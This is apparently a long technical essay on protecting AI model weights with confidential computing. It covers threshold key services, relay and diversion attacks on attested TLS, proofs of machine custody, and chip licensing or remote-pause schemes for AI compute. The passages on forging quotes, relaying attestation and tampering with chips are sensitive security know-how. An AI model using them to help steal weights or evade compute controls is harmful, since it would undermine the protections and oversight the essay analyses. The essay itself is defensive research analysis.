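A threshold also doesn't prevent the attack on the committee's model. When a false server presents its quote, seven honest nodes all verify the signature, find the approved measurement on the ledger and jointly derive the key for the attacker. Splitting the root prevents theft from the key service but doesn't change who may request a key. A genuine model server also still holds its whole application key in one machine's memory.

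### Rotation, separate keys and mixed vendors

Changing keys regularly works best for data that nobody needs to keep. Microsoft's confidential inferencing, for example, encrypts prompts to a public key that it replaces periodically. If the service and every model server delete the old private key, an attacker who breaks in later can't decrypt earlier prompts. Replacing Secret Network's seed, however, would protect only new transactions, because the old ciphertexts are on a public blockchain, where anyone may have copied them and nobody can delete them. Changing the key for model weights likewise doesn't protect ciphertext that an attacker has already copied.

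Separate keys for each application are more useful against forged quotes. An attacker who claims one application's measurement gets only that application's keys, whereas Secret Network gave the forger a secret that covered every contract. But if the service derives all the application keys from one root, leaking the root exposes them all. A developer with a few very valuable models could generate an independent key for each and keep them in different key services. That means running more services, so it is worth the trouble mainly when there are few keys.

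Using processors from two manufacturers can restore some independence. Suppose four of the seven nodes run on Intel and three on AMD, any five shares are enough, and each manufacturer has a separate 1% chance of a flaw that exposes all its nodes. An Intel flaw gives the attacker four shares, with about a 14% chance of getting at least one more from the AMD nodes. An AMD flaw gives the attacker three shares, with about a 1.4% chance of getting at least two more from the Intel nodes. The total chance that the root leaks is about 0.17%, compared with 1% when all seven nodes come from one manufacturer.

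The service could make a leak less likely by splitting the root into two parts, both required, and sharing one among the Intel nodes with a threshold of three out of four and the other among the AMD nodes with a threshold of two out of three. Under the same assumptions, the leak probability would be about 0.018%, roughly 1 in 5,600, but the service would be down about 2.1% of the time instead of 0.38%.

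These figures depend on the two manufacturers' flaws being unrelated. That is plausible for Fabricked, BREAKFAST and StackWarp, which exploit details of AMD's design, but false for Battering RAM, TEE.fail and DDRop, which work against both companies' processors because both leave the memory bus exposed. Mixing vendors is a good defence against firmware bugs, but the service's security against physical attacks still depends on who can reach the machines.

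## Genuine attestation from the wrong machine: relay attacks and proof of location

A quote identifies the software and shows that the processor is genuine, but it doesn't show where the machine is or who has physical access to it. A server in a guarded data centre and an identical one in a garage can both produce valid quotes.

An attacker who wants the committee's model could therefore buy an Intel server, download the encrypted weights and run the approved build unchanged, without forging anything. The key service would receive a genuine quote and send $k$ to a genuine enclave, which the attacker could then break into. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes an interposer that takes minutes to install and can switch an Intel TDX virtual machine into debug mode.

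*Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) points out that a company running an AI service knows where its machines are, but its customers have no cryptographic way to find out.

### A server without a name

Similar problems affect the connection to an enclave. TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic, begins with an exchange called the handshake. The server sends a certificate in which a recognised authority vouches that a public key belongs to the server's domain name, and the two sides then agree on session keys. Attested TLS adds a quote, so the client also learns what software the server is running.

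Some versions send the quote instead of the certificate, so nobody vouches for the server's name. *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) found this problem in Intel's RA-TLS and in a draft standard at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains the internet's protocols. The measurement doesn't establish the name either, because it leaves out the hostname, as Sardar and a co-presenter noted at the open-source software conference FOSDEM (2026).

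The result is a diversion attack:

1. The attacker extracts the attestation key from one machine, which can be anywhere in the world.
2. The attacker takes control of the network between a client and the server it wants, and redirects the connection.
3. The attacker's computer answers with a quote that contains the approved measurement and the attacker's own public key.
4. The client finds that the quote is valid and sends its data to the attacker.

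The IETF's draft *RATS Security Considerations* (2026) lists the same two requirements for the attack: control of the network and any one machine's attestation key. A client that also checked an ordinary certificate would reject the connection unless the attacker had a certificate for the server's name.

### Seven ways to tie a quote to a connection

A relay attack can use a genuine quote from the right server, but the attacker then needs the enclave's private TLS key. Faulty software could leak the key, or weak random numbers could make it predictable. *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) cites a flaw in AMD's Zen 5 processors, which could return insufficiently random values while reporting success.

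The attacker intercepts a client's connection and passes the client's nonce to the real enclave. The enclave returns a quote containing the nonce and the enclave's own public key. The attacker forwards the quote and signs the handshake with the stolen private key, so the client shares its session keys with the attacker.

Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet tested seven choices of what to put in the quote's free bytes. They used ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks.

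| Method | What the quote includes | Where the researchers found it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The random number that the client sends in TLS | An earlier design of Meta's Private Processing |
| 2 | A separate nonce for attestation | No system named |
| 3 | An early exporter, a value that TLS computes at the start of the handshake | No system named |
| 4 | The server's public key | No system named |
| 5 | Methods 2 and 3 together | No system named |
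| 6 | Methods 2 and 4 together | Edgeless Systems' Contrast, Cocos AI, a Confidential Computing Consortium project, Meta's updated design |
| 7 | Methods 2, 3 and 4 together | A version of the draft IETF standard |

None of the seven prevented relay attacks. *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* (Van Lare, 2026) explains that the enclave produces its quote before the key for application data exists, so the quote can't depend on that key.

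According to *Защищенные чаты WhatsApp и скрытая подмена серверов*, a Russian news report (Antipov, 2026), attestation early in the connection confirms the right server but doesn't guarantee that later data goes to the same machine. Sardar and colleagues therefore recommend requesting a quote after the handshake that includes a value derived from the session's secret. An attacker in the middle has one session with the client and another with the enclave, each with a different secret, so the enclave's quote fails the client's check.

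*Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) presents TLSLatch, which ties attestation to the current connection without changing the application or its TLS library. It also checks the server's identity separately.

SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw*, a summary of an article in The Register, presents diversion and the seven failed methods as one finding. The test of those methods covered only relay attacks, under a model in which diversion was already fixed.

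### Replies from vendors and the IETF

The researchers first reported the relay flaw to a vendor on 7 October 2025. It became public as CVE-2026-33697 on 26 March 2026, with a severity of 7.5 out of 10. The entry covers versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 of Cocos AI, a platform for computing on several parties' private data. The score is for a difficult attack that requires local access. Antipov found no reports of attacks on real systems.

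The affected projects responded differently:

- Cocos AI published an advisory in March, and its developers discussed the limits of their design in Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina's *TLS and TEEs*. In August it disclosed two worse faults. One let its AMD version accept a quote whose free bytes were empty or missing, so nothing tied the quote to the connection.
- Edgeless Systems, which makes the container software Contrast, published an advisory about relay attacks on 29 July. The September draft by Sardar and colleagues still lists Contrast as vulnerable.
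- Privasys, another developer of attested connections, archived its handshake version on 4 September and moved to attestation after the handshake.
- Meta's Private Processing runs AI features on WhatsApp messages inside enclaves. In August 2025, Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025), a commissioned audit, had already reported that its attestation lacked guarantees of freshness. An earlier version of the draft on the IETF's website placed Meta's design under method 1, and the September version places it under method 6 and calls it still vulnerable. The draft's timeline records no reply from Meta. The third version of Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), the system's white paper, bears the date 20 October 2026, so the design may have changed since.

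The vulnerable IETF draft standard was withdrawn on 23 July, and a working group called SEAT is now developing a replacement. According to Sardar (2026), SEAT is the first IETF working group with formal analysis in its charter. One proposal keeps the quote in the handshake and adds a second one afterwards. Sardar and colleagues object that the second quote might stop relays on its own, in which case the first would only add complexity.

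Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft, and Sardar and colleagues wrote theirs to argue a position. Its tally of 14 published vulnerabilities counts the original Cocos AI flaw three times, because three databases list it. It also includes a Contrast fault that, judging by its title, concerns the substitution of container images. The draft calls attested TLS one of the weakest links in confidential computing because the score of 7.5 is higher than Fabricked's, for example. But WireTap and TEE.fail have no scores, because the manufacturers excluded physical attacks. The main result is better supported. The ESORICS security conference accepted the paper after peer review, and the ProVerif files are public, so others can rerun the analysis.

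### Which of the committee's connections are exposed

An attacker who relays another machine's quote to the committee's key service can't read the reply without that machine's private key. But the developer also sends $k$ to the service once, at the start.

| Connection | Could a diversion attack expose the data? | Could a relay attack expose the data? |
|---|---|---|
| The developer gives $k$ to the key service | Yes, if the developer checks only the quote | Only if the key service's private key leaks |
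| The key service sends $k$ to a model server | The attacker has no need to divert anything, and can request $k$ with a forged quote | Only if the server's private key leaks |
| A user sends a prompt to the server | Yes, if the user checks only the quote | Yes, if the server's TLS key leaks and the quote comes during the handshake |

The developer's upload is the easiest to overlook. It happens once per model, and an attacker who diverts it gets $k$ without going through the ledger. The developer can prevent this by also checking the key service's certificate, or by recording the service's public key in person.

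When a key is released to the server, an attacker could record the encrypted reply and decrypt it if the server's private key leaked later. The server should therefore use each key pair for only one request and then delete it. *Why Your RA-TLS Private Key Is the Weakest Link* (Kolga and Albers, 2026) proposes protecting the TLS key with SVSM, a small, more privileged layer inside an AMD confidential virtual machine.

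Van Lare recommends a sequence much like the committee's, in which an enclave passes attestation, receives a secret and then uses it to authenticate its connections. He claims that this makes diversion to another location impossible. This claim is too strong, because the approved build running in the attacker's garage would also pass attestation and receive the secret. Van Lare works for Anjuna, which sells software built this way.

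### Statements of custody

To keep $k$ out of the garage, the release rule needs a fifth condition:

$$d_Q \in D$$

Here $d_Q$ is the identifier of the chip that produced the quote, and $D$ is the set of chips that a trusted operator says it holds. A contract can store $D$ as a device list, but somebody still has to find out where each chip is.

The condition also limits forgery. Intel's certificates tie each attestation key to a chip's identifier, so an attacker who steals a key from a second-hand server can only forge quotes under that server's identifier, as *TEE Anchor* explains. If no operator has vouched for that server, the forged quote fails the condition. The condition doesn't stop a relay attack that uses a quote from a machine an operator has vouched for, because the quote's identifier is correct.

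Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement (POE) is the most direct version. A server's owner reads the machine's Platform Instance ID, which also appears in Intel's certificate for the machine, and signs a statement containing it. A verifier checks the owner's signature and compares the ID in the statement with the one in the certificate. Any owner can sign, including a small hosting company, but the verifier has to decide which owners to trust.

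Rezabek and colleagues rely on a second piece of hardware. Their design, Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA), uses a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that records hashes of the software a computer starts, or a virtual version of one:

1. The cloud provider issues a certificate for the TPM's identity key.
2. The verifier collects a quote from the confidential virtual machine and a separately signed report from the TPM.
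3. It checks that the quote authenticates the TPM's signing key and that the measurements covered by both agree.

The cross-check is meant to catch an attacker who combines a quote from a machine in a garage with a TPM report from one in a data centre. Rezabek and colleagues formally prove that it does, and they built a prototype with Intel TDX on Google's cloud. The design doesn't yet work on AMD SEV-SNP, which lacks registers for software that loads after launch. *TEE Anchor* cites a time of 300 to 550 milliseconds for a TPM report. This delay hardly matters when a server requests a key only at start-up.

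The DCEA paper's title, Proof of Cloud, is also the name of a separate alliance that keeps a registry of hardware. People called witnesses verify that a particular provider controls a particular machine. This works even when the provider won't sign anything, but somebody has to check every processor. The alliance plans to add DCEA as a second level and continuous monitoring as a third.

*TEE Anchor* proposes an alternative to POE that also covers AMD and Arm processors. An organisation issues an ordinary certificate for each chip's identifier and can revoke it without waiting for the manufacturer. The check takes about five milliseconds. AMD already offers cloud companies their own signing keys, called VLEKs, which tie a report to the company, but these keys don't appear to be available to other organisations.

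| System | Who vouches for the machine | What they vouch for | Can a smart contract check it? | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POE | The machine's owner | The chip's identifier | In principle, but it needs a verifier that nobody had written | Specified; accounts differ on whether Intel has shipped it |
| DCEA | The cloud provider, through the TPM's certificate | The TPM's identity key | Not demonstrated | Research prototype |
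| Proof of Cloud alliance | Human witnesses | Which provider controls the chip | No | First level only, with no searchable public registry |
| *TEE Anchor* | Any organisation | The chip's identifier | Not demonstrated | Open-source prototype |

The sources may disagree about POE because they were written at different times. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, the post by a Ritual employee, reported that Intel's tools weren't out yet. *TEE Anchor*, from September 2026, says Intel ships POE with its standard attestation software.

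Participants in the IETF discussions asked how a verifier would learn which identifiers are legitimate. A smart contract could hold the public keys of approved operators for the committee. Committee members would then have to vote on operators as well as software, and remove any operator whose signing key leaked.

### What Google, Azure and AWS attest

The Ritual employee's post compares the three largest cloud companies. Google passes on Intel's standard quote without adding its own signature. It publishes its firmware and signs the firmware's measurements, but anyone can run the same firmware on their own machine and get a quote that looks as if it came from a Google machine. Google was reportedly working on a way to tie quotes to its own machines, which might be ready by mid-2026.

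The firmware is closed source. Google's hosts also supply tables that describe the hardware, and these contain code that the guest operating system runs with access to its private memory. Google didn't publish signed reference values for the tables, so a host could use them to insert a back door without changing the firmware's measurement.

Azure does vouch for location, by giving each virtual machine a virtual TPM whose certificates chain to a Microsoft root certificate. But the Intel quote measures a layer of Microsoft software beneath the customer's operating system, and outsiders can't verify that the running copy of that layer was built from the published source. Sardar (2025) asks who owns the secret from which Azure derives the virtual TPM's identity key.

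AWS's Nitro Enclaves rely on Amazon's hypervisor for isolation and lack the kind of memory encryption that Intel and AMD provide. But a single document signed by AWS attests to both the software and the operator.

| Provider | Does the provider vouch for the machine? | Can a smart contract check the evidence directly? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, ordinary confidential virtual machines | No | The Intel quote, for about 4 to 5 million gas | Nothing shows that the machine is Google's |
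| Google Confidential Space | Yes, with a signed token | Not established | Runs only containers |
| Azure | Yes, through the virtual TPM | The Intel quote alone, not the full chain | Customers can't audit the running Microsoft layer |
| AWS Nitro | Yes, in the same document | Yes, for about 63 million gas | No protection from an AWS insider with physical access |

Checking a Nitro document on Ethereum takes more than ten times as much gas, the chain's measure of computation, as checking an Intel quote. A key service can run either check off-chain and read only the list of approved operators from the ledger.

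### Orders that an operator must obey

All these remedies require trust in whoever guards the machine, and governments can give that party orders. The Ritual employee cites national security letters, which are US demands for records that usually forbid the recipient to tell the customer. The US government issued more than 11,000 in 2023, but the law limits them to records such as subscriber and billing data, so an order to tamper with a server would need another legal basis. The operator would still be the obvious recipient of such an order, since it controls the firmware, the network and every route by which data leaves the enclave.

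The post also suggests, explicitly as speculation, that Intel and AMD keep the root keys of the chips they sell and that a government could demand those too. With those keys and the operator's cooperation, a government could defeat the whole arrangement while custody statements still passed every check.

Spreading the key service over several countries helps only if each node holds only a share of the root key. With the earlier threshold of five out of seven, a government that can reach at most four nodes couldn't reconstruct the root key from their shares. It could still target a model server in its own country, which holds all of $k$.

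According to the draft by Sardar and colleagues, the deputy spokesperson for Germany's Federal Office for Information Security also told The Register that confidential computing alone doesn't meet the requirements for digital sovereignty.

### Whether to rely on the operator

Some people who build these systems think relying on the operator is reasonable. The Ritual employee's post quotes Dionna Glaze, who worked on Google's confidential computing before moving to Apple, as rejecting the aim of removing the host from the circle of trust. In her view, the technology is meant to make it too expensive to force a provider to disclose customers' data, and a cloud company wouldn't order staff to steal from customers because one whistleblower could ruin its business. Rezabek and colleagues make the same assumption when they treat the data centre as a disinterested third party with more to lose than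 to gain.

A reader of the post objected that its first half explains why nobody should trust TEEs when governments can compel cloud companies, while its second half recommends trusting those companies. The author replied that the known physical attacks require the attacker to have possession of the machine, and a custody statement closes that gap, but conceded that the legal threat remains. The author hopes for chips that resist physical tampering, which are still years away.

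The reply is convincing about thieves and dishonest hosting companies, but its argument from reputation is weaker against a secret order. The argument depends on someone finding out, which a gag order is meant to prevent. If the story did emerge, the provider could say it had obeyed the law. Requiring a custody statement from a large cloud company is therefore worthwhile if the committee is mainly worried about theft by criminals. If the committee fears the government that has authority over that company, it should run the model elsewhere.

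Custody statements offer the least protection for models installed on customers' premises. The customer is the most likely thief there, and could truthfully sign an endorsement for the server. The developer would need an independent party to guard the machine, which removes much of the reason for putting it there.

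## Licences for AI chips and the proposal to pause computation remotely

The committee's key service controls who receives $k$, but someone who already has the unencrypted weights doesn't need $k$ and can run the model on any suitable hardware. Several proposals would therefore put the check in the AI chip itself. The chip would do a limited amount of work, whatever model it was running, and then stop or slow down until it received new permission.

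Most of these proposals come from people who worry about dangerous AI systems or smuggled chips, and who usually want to restrain the chip's owner.

### A signed budget of operations

O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, call the basic scheme offline licensing. A licence is a signed file that allows one chip a certain amount of computation. A meter on the chip counts what the chip uses, and a throttle slows or stops it when the allowance runs out. The chip needs no internet connection, because someone can bring the file in on a storage device. The scheme works as follows:

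1. The manufacturer gives the chip a permanent identifier $d$ and stores the licence issuer's public key, $pk_A$, in memory that the owner can't alter.
2. The issuer signs a licence containing the identifier, a serial number $n$ and a budget of $B$ operations.
3. The chip checks the licence. If it is valid, the chip adds $B$ to its allowance and stores $n$ as its latest serial number, $n_d$.
4. The meter subtracts each operation from the allowance. At zero, the throttle takes effect.

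The check in step 3 is

$$\text{accept} \iff \mathrm{Verify}(pk_A, \sigma, (d', n, B)) \;\wedge\; d' = d \;\wedge\; n > n_d$$

where $\sigma$ is the issuer's signature and $d'$ the identifier in the licence. The signature stops owners from writing their own licences, the identifier stops them from using one licence on many chips, and the serial number stops them from using it twice. O'Gara and colleagues have the chip reject serial numbers lower than the latest one. It must also reject an equal number, or the owner could load the newest licence again and again. The chip also has to remember $n_d$ and its allowance through a power cut, with the same protection against rollback that a run counter needs.

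The meter could count arithmetic operations, memory transfers, energy or clock cycles. O'Gara and colleagues cite an argument for clock cycles, which are easy to count and fairly hard to falsify.

A chip running continuously at $10^{15}$ operations a second performs $8.64 \times 10^{19}$ in a day. If the owner runs it at half speed, a licence for that many operations lasts two days. An owner who collects 30 such licences before a ban can keep the chip running at full speed for 30 days after it. The issuer could prevent hoarding by withholding each new licence until the chip signs a statement that the old one is nearly used up. The issuer could also put an expiry date in the licence, but then the chip needs a clock that its owner can't change.

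### Firmware, off-switches and FlexHEG

The quickest way to enforce a licence is through firmware, the low-level software that controls a chip. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that this would take less than a year, but rates its resistance to tampering as low. As a precedent, the paper gives Intel On Demand, through which Intel sold licences that unlock features of its server processors. This precedent shows that the mechanism can work for paying customers, but they have much less reason to attack it than a government that wants to train a forbidden model.

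Another design builds the check into the chip itself. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a proposal to spread thousands of small security blocks across the chip. Each block controls a piece of logic that the chip needs and disables that logic when the block's licence runs out. At 40,000 transistors per block, 10,000 blocks would use about 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors on an NVIDIA H100. Ansari doubts that 40,000 is enough once designers add protection against voltage tampering and attackers who measure power use.

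Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose a more general system, FlexHEG. A "guarantee processor" monitors the AI chip and checks its work against a set of rules, which might limit the number of operations or require a licence. A secure enclosure protects both from tampering. In the strongest version, the guarantee processor sits directly in the chip's data path, so it does not rely on the chip's own reports. One way to build this is to replace the network controller that connects each chip to the others.

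The enclosure's job depends on what the owner has promised. If inspectors only want to verify past work, the enclosure just has to show whether someone has opened it. A promise about future work needs stronger protection, because an owner who doesn't mind getting caught can open the enclosure and keep using the chip. For such promises, Petrie and Aarne want the enclosure to disable the chip permanently before an intruder can bypass the rules.

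### Who signs the licences

O'Gara and colleagues have a "license provider" issue licences and don't mention a ledger. Al Ramiah and colleagues want a central authority, either a national regulator or a treaty body, to set quotas and renew them. The authority could stop large training runs on chips it licensed years earlier by refusing renewals, so they call the scheme a pause button. They suggest blockchains for tracking chips and batches of silicon wafers, but not for licences. FlexHEG accepts new rules only when enough designated parties approve them, and its 25 design requirements don't include a ledger.

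O'Gara and colleagues list licensing by several parties as an open problem. The arithmetic has an awkward side. If a licence needs $q$ signatures from $N$ governments, any

$$N - q + 1$$

of them can stop the chips by refusing to sign. With five governments and a threshold of three, it takes three refusals. If all five must sign, any one of them can shut down every chip in the scheme.

Ansari reports a proposal to require approval from all or a majority of a set of governments, and says that this could reduce single-party control over the off-switch. A majority rule could do so, but a unanimity rule would let any one government switch the chips off by withholding approval. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), recommends that several parties approve any enforcement action. Because enforcement in a licensing scheme means withholding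 a signature, the issuer could follow this recommendation only by renewing licences automatically unless, say, three governments objected.

### What a ledger would add

A chip can enforce shared control without a ledger by storing five public keys and counting the signatures on a licence. A ledger becomes useful when renewal is automatic, because objections need to be recorded where the issuer can't ignore them. The issuer's signing software could run in an enclave and apply the same kind of rule as the committee's key service, renewing a licence only if a recent ledger state contains fewer than three objections.

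A public record would also let governments check the issuer, which could otherwise secretly give a favoured company ten times its quota. Al Ramiah and colleagues worry that a developer could stay under per-chip limits by splitting a large training run into small pieces. If the ledger linked each licence to the chip's owner, anyone could add up an owner's total across all their chips.

For this to work, the chip must refuse any licence that isn't on the ledger. Otherwise the issuer could sign one privately and hand it over. If 100,000 chips each receive a licence every day, the log grows by 36.5 million entries a year, and a Merkle proof that a licence is in a log of that size takes 26 hashes, or 832 bytes. An offline chip can't compare its copy of the log with anyone else's, so it would also need witnesses' signatures to protect it from a split view.

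Competitors could use the record to see how much computation each company buys. To prevent this, the issuer could publish only commitments to the quantities, but then outsiders couldn't add them up without further cryptography.

A ledger can't show whether the meter is accurate, whether the throttle works, or what a chip's operations were used for. It also has no information about unregistered chips.

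### Leases and the time a revoked workload keeps running

Nobody can recall a key once an enclave has received it, but a lease can limit how long the approved program uses it. When the lease expires, the program deletes the key and the decrypted weights. This also requires a reliable clock, and the lease does not stop a thief who has already copied the key from a broken enclave.

Suppose a lease lasts for time $L$ and the enclave renews it every $R$. After a revocation, the workload keeps running until its current lease ends. If the revocation comes at a random moment, the extra time is

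$$\text{at most } L, \qquad \text{on average } L - \frac{R}{2}$$

A lawful workload keeps running through any ledger outage shorter than $L - R$, but stops during any outage longer than $L$. The table compares an enclave that renews only when its lease ends with one that renews halfway through.

| Lease | Renewal | Longest time a revoked workload runs | Average time | Outage that can stop a lawful workload | Outage that stops every workload |
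|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hour | At the end | 1 hour | 30 minutes | Any outage at the moment of renewal | Over 1 hour |
| One hour | Every 30 minutes | 1 hour | 45 minutes | Over 30 minutes | Over 1 hour |
| One day | At the end | 24 hours | 12 hours | Any outage at the moment of renewal | Over 24 hours |
| One day | Every 12 hours | 24 hours | 18 hours | Over 12 hours | Over 24 hours |
| 30 days | At the end | 30 days | 15 days | Any outage at the moment of renewal | Over 30 days |
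| 30 days | Every 15 days | 30 days | 22.5 days | Over 15 days | Over 30 days |

Renewing licences early protects lawful users from outages but lengthens the average delay before a revocation takes effect. No renewal schedule avoids this trade-off, because an enclave can't distinguish a broken ledger from a host that is hiding a revocation. A licence that lets an honest operator keep running through an outage also lets a dishonest one run for just as long after disconnecting from the network.

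The ledger's own delays add to the length of the lease. If the key service accepts ledger states up to 20 minutes old, a one-hour lease can remain valid until 80 minutes after the revocation. If the revocation first has to pass through dstack's standard 48-hour timelock, the total delay is more than two days, and shortening the lease makes little difference.

After a revocation, 10,000 chips that each perform $10^{15}$ operations a second could do up to $3.6 \times 10^{22}$ further operations under a one-hour lease, $8.6 \times 10^{23}$ under a one-day lease and $2.6 \times 10^{25}$ under a 30-day lease. The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations has "high impact capabilities". A developer with a 30-day lease could therefore train such a model from scratch after losing permission, even at 40% of the chips' full speed.

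For a data centre with a good connection, a one-day lease renewed every hour looks like a sensible default. Lawful workloads would survive a 23-hour outage, and a pause would take full effect within a day. The ledger load would be manageable, since half a million chips renewing hourly would make about 139 requests a second, and CORDE's three-node ledger handled about 880. An owner who fears that a flawed build is leaking users' prompts might prefer a one-hour lease. At an isolated site where someone has to carry licences in by hand, a 30-day lease may be the only practical choice.

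Unlike a time-based lease, a budget of operations needs no clock and limits the work a chip can do after a revocation, however long the chip takes.

### Weights in plain form

A lease on a key also depends on the weights being encrypted everywhere else, but the weights of many models aren't. Developers publish the weights of some models, and Ansari notes that nobody can recall or patch a model after its release. A thief or a careless employee may have an unencrypted copy of a private model.

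| What someone has | Does control of the key stop them? | Does a licence on the chip stop them? |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted weights but no key | Yes | Yes, if their chip needs a licence |
| An approved enclave that already has the key | When its lease ends | When its budget runs out |
| Plain weights and a chip that needs a licence | No | Yes, when its budget runs out |
| Plain weights and a chip that needs no licence | No | No |

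The chip's licence limits all computation equally, so it can't allow one model and forbid another unless something else on the machine identifies the model. A budget that prevents large training runs may also leave plenty for fine-tuning, which adapts an existing model through further training. Ansari cites an estimate that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the computation used in the original training.

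Al Ramiah and colleagues describe model locking, a way to prevent unencrypted copies of the weights from existing. The chip encrypts the weights during training, and an oversight body holds the decryption key. The developer never has the key, unlike the committee's developer, who could have kept a copy of $k$. The developer can still train and test the model on its own locked hardware, so the scheme controls release and theft but not misuse inside the company. It also requires changes to the chip, which the researchers expect to take one to five years.

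### Owners who keep the hardware for years

A chip's owner can spend years looking for a way around the licence. Researchers have extracted Intel attestation keys with equipment that cost under $1,000. Petrie and Aarne describe a common attack in which the owner installs altered firmware and disturbs the chip's voltage exactly when the chip checks the firmware's signature.

Offline licensing has one advantage over attestation. With a single stolen attestation key, an attacker can forge quotes from anywhere. A licensed chip holds only the issuer's public key, which cannot be used to forge licences, so the owner has to tamper with each chip separately. Ansari argues that even a government would find it uneconomic to open up and edit thousands of chips. The more serious dangers are a flaw that can be exploited on every chip, a back door added at the factory, and theft of the issuer's private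 key.

Ansari therefore sets a different standard for governments than for companies and criminals. Cheating only has to cost companies and criminals more than obeying, but cheating by a government has to leave evidence that inspectors can find, much as they look for diverted nuclear material. The standard for governments suits a treaty whose members want to stay in it, but it wouldn't stop a government that had decided to break the treaty openly.

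Chips without the new protections will also remain in use for a long time. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding FlexHEG to all the leading chip designs would take one to four years, and that older chips would stay useful for the most advanced AI for another 2.7 to 3.9 years, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years from when manufacturers begin. Their goal was large-scale deployment by 2027. Even if manufacturers had started when the report came out in April 2025, older chips would stay useful until at least late 2028, so Petrie and Aarne also consider hardware that technicians could add to existing servers.

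A firmware update could reach existing chips sooner, but their owners would have to install it. An owner who wanted to avoid licensing could keep the old firmware, unless the manufacturer required the update for something the owner needed.

### Ratings of feasibility

Ansari reviewed the literature on 20 hardware mechanisms and rated each on a four-point scale. "Currently deployable" mechanisms have working systems or prototypes, and "near-term" ones need engineering but no basic research. Those that "require R&D" are plausible but lack a working prototype, and "speculative" ones are only concepts.

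| Mechanism | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|
| Legal licences for training runs, based on reporting | Currently deployable |
| The same licences, enforced by hardware | Requires R&D |
| Software that verifies a chip's location | Near-term |
| Cryptographic licences built on today's commercial TEEs | Near-term |
| Cryptographic licences that can resist a hostile government | Requires R&D |
| Attestation of AI workloads by TEEs, for use by regulators | Requires R&D |
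| Meters that count operations on the chip | Requires R&D |
| FlexHEG | Requires R&D |
| Off-switches built into the chip | Requires R&D |
| Disabling chips remotely | Requires R&D technically, speculative politically |
| Training runs that need several parties' signatures | Speculative |

The ratings are Ansari's own reading of other people's papers, and Ansari took the more cautious view where those papers disagreed. Even so, they show a clear pattern: the mechanisms that can be used now mostly depend on cooperation or inspection, while the pause button needs a trustworthy meter and throttle that nobody has built.

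The rating for TEE attestation relies partly on an outdated claim. Ansari, citing an older paper about the H100 generation, writes that GPUs in confidential mode can't yet work together on one task, but the Blackwell GPUs that Asad and Grunseid tested can do this. The largest training runs use thousands of chips across many servers, and protecting a whole cluster is harder. Petrie and Aarne noted in 2025 that confidential mode blocked outside devices from accessing a GPU's memory directly, and that NVIDIA might have to change this to make work across servers efficient. A meter on each chip avoids this difficulty because it can count operations without protecting the links between chips.

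### Commercial TEEs as a first step

Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, considers whether regulators could start with the TEEs that companies already use. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns to halt the development of superintelligent AI, published the paper through its technical governance fellowship. The paper doesn't necessarily represent MIRI's views.

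The case in favour rests on commercial demand. Apple, Google and WhatsApp already run AI services in enclaves because customers want privacy, so regulators wouldn't have to persuade companies to start from nothing. An inspector could check the attestation of every server in a data centre, much as users' devices already do. The inspector could then read the approved code to confirm that it includes the required safety filters and logs, without anyone having to read users' conversations.

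The main gap is that attestation covers an enclave, not a whole machine. The owner could run an approved enclave for the inspector and, beside it, a second one without safety filters or logs. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 GPUs that each perform $10^{15}$ operations a second, and 1% of their work is hidden. In about 116 days, the hidden work would reach $10^{24}$ operations, the strict threshold in a treaty MIRI has proposed. A RAND licensing design described by Ansari would leave a gap of the same size, because it slows unlicensed chips to 1% of their normal speed instead of stopping them.

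An accurate meter would close the first gap by counting the work of both enclaves. If no such meter is available, Gloria Z suggests measuring the building's power use and network traffic, repeating randomly chosen computations, and setting surprise tests that a GPU can pass in time only if the declared model is in its memory. Even combined, these methods do not yet reliably limit hidden work.

The other unsolved problem is that the manufacturer could forge attestations for its own chips. A country is unlikely to accept a treaty whose evidence depends entirely on companies based in a rival country. Gloria Z hopes for chip designs that anyone can inspect, and points to OpenTitan and Caliptra, two open designs for security components.

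Gloria Z calls the security flaws in TEEs numerous but fixable. That seems right for software and future chips, but it is too optimistic about Intel processors already in use, because no patch can fix their memory encryption.

Baker and colleagues treat security features on the chip as one of six ways to verify an agreement. The others are network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and intelligence work. They warn that the chip features can probably be circumvented until research makes much more progress, whereas whistleblower programmes and interviews could start with little preparation.

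Commercial TEEs therefore look useful for regulation within one country, where inspectors can visit and a company that cheats risks prosecution. They are a poor basis for a treaty between rival countries, at least without the other five methods.

### Tracking first, licences later

US lawmakers have so far concentrated on finding chips. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to have a way to show whether they have been diverted. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement and allows software, firmware, hardware or physical measures, including periodic audits. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that owners could hide chips before an audit unless it came at random or on very short notice.

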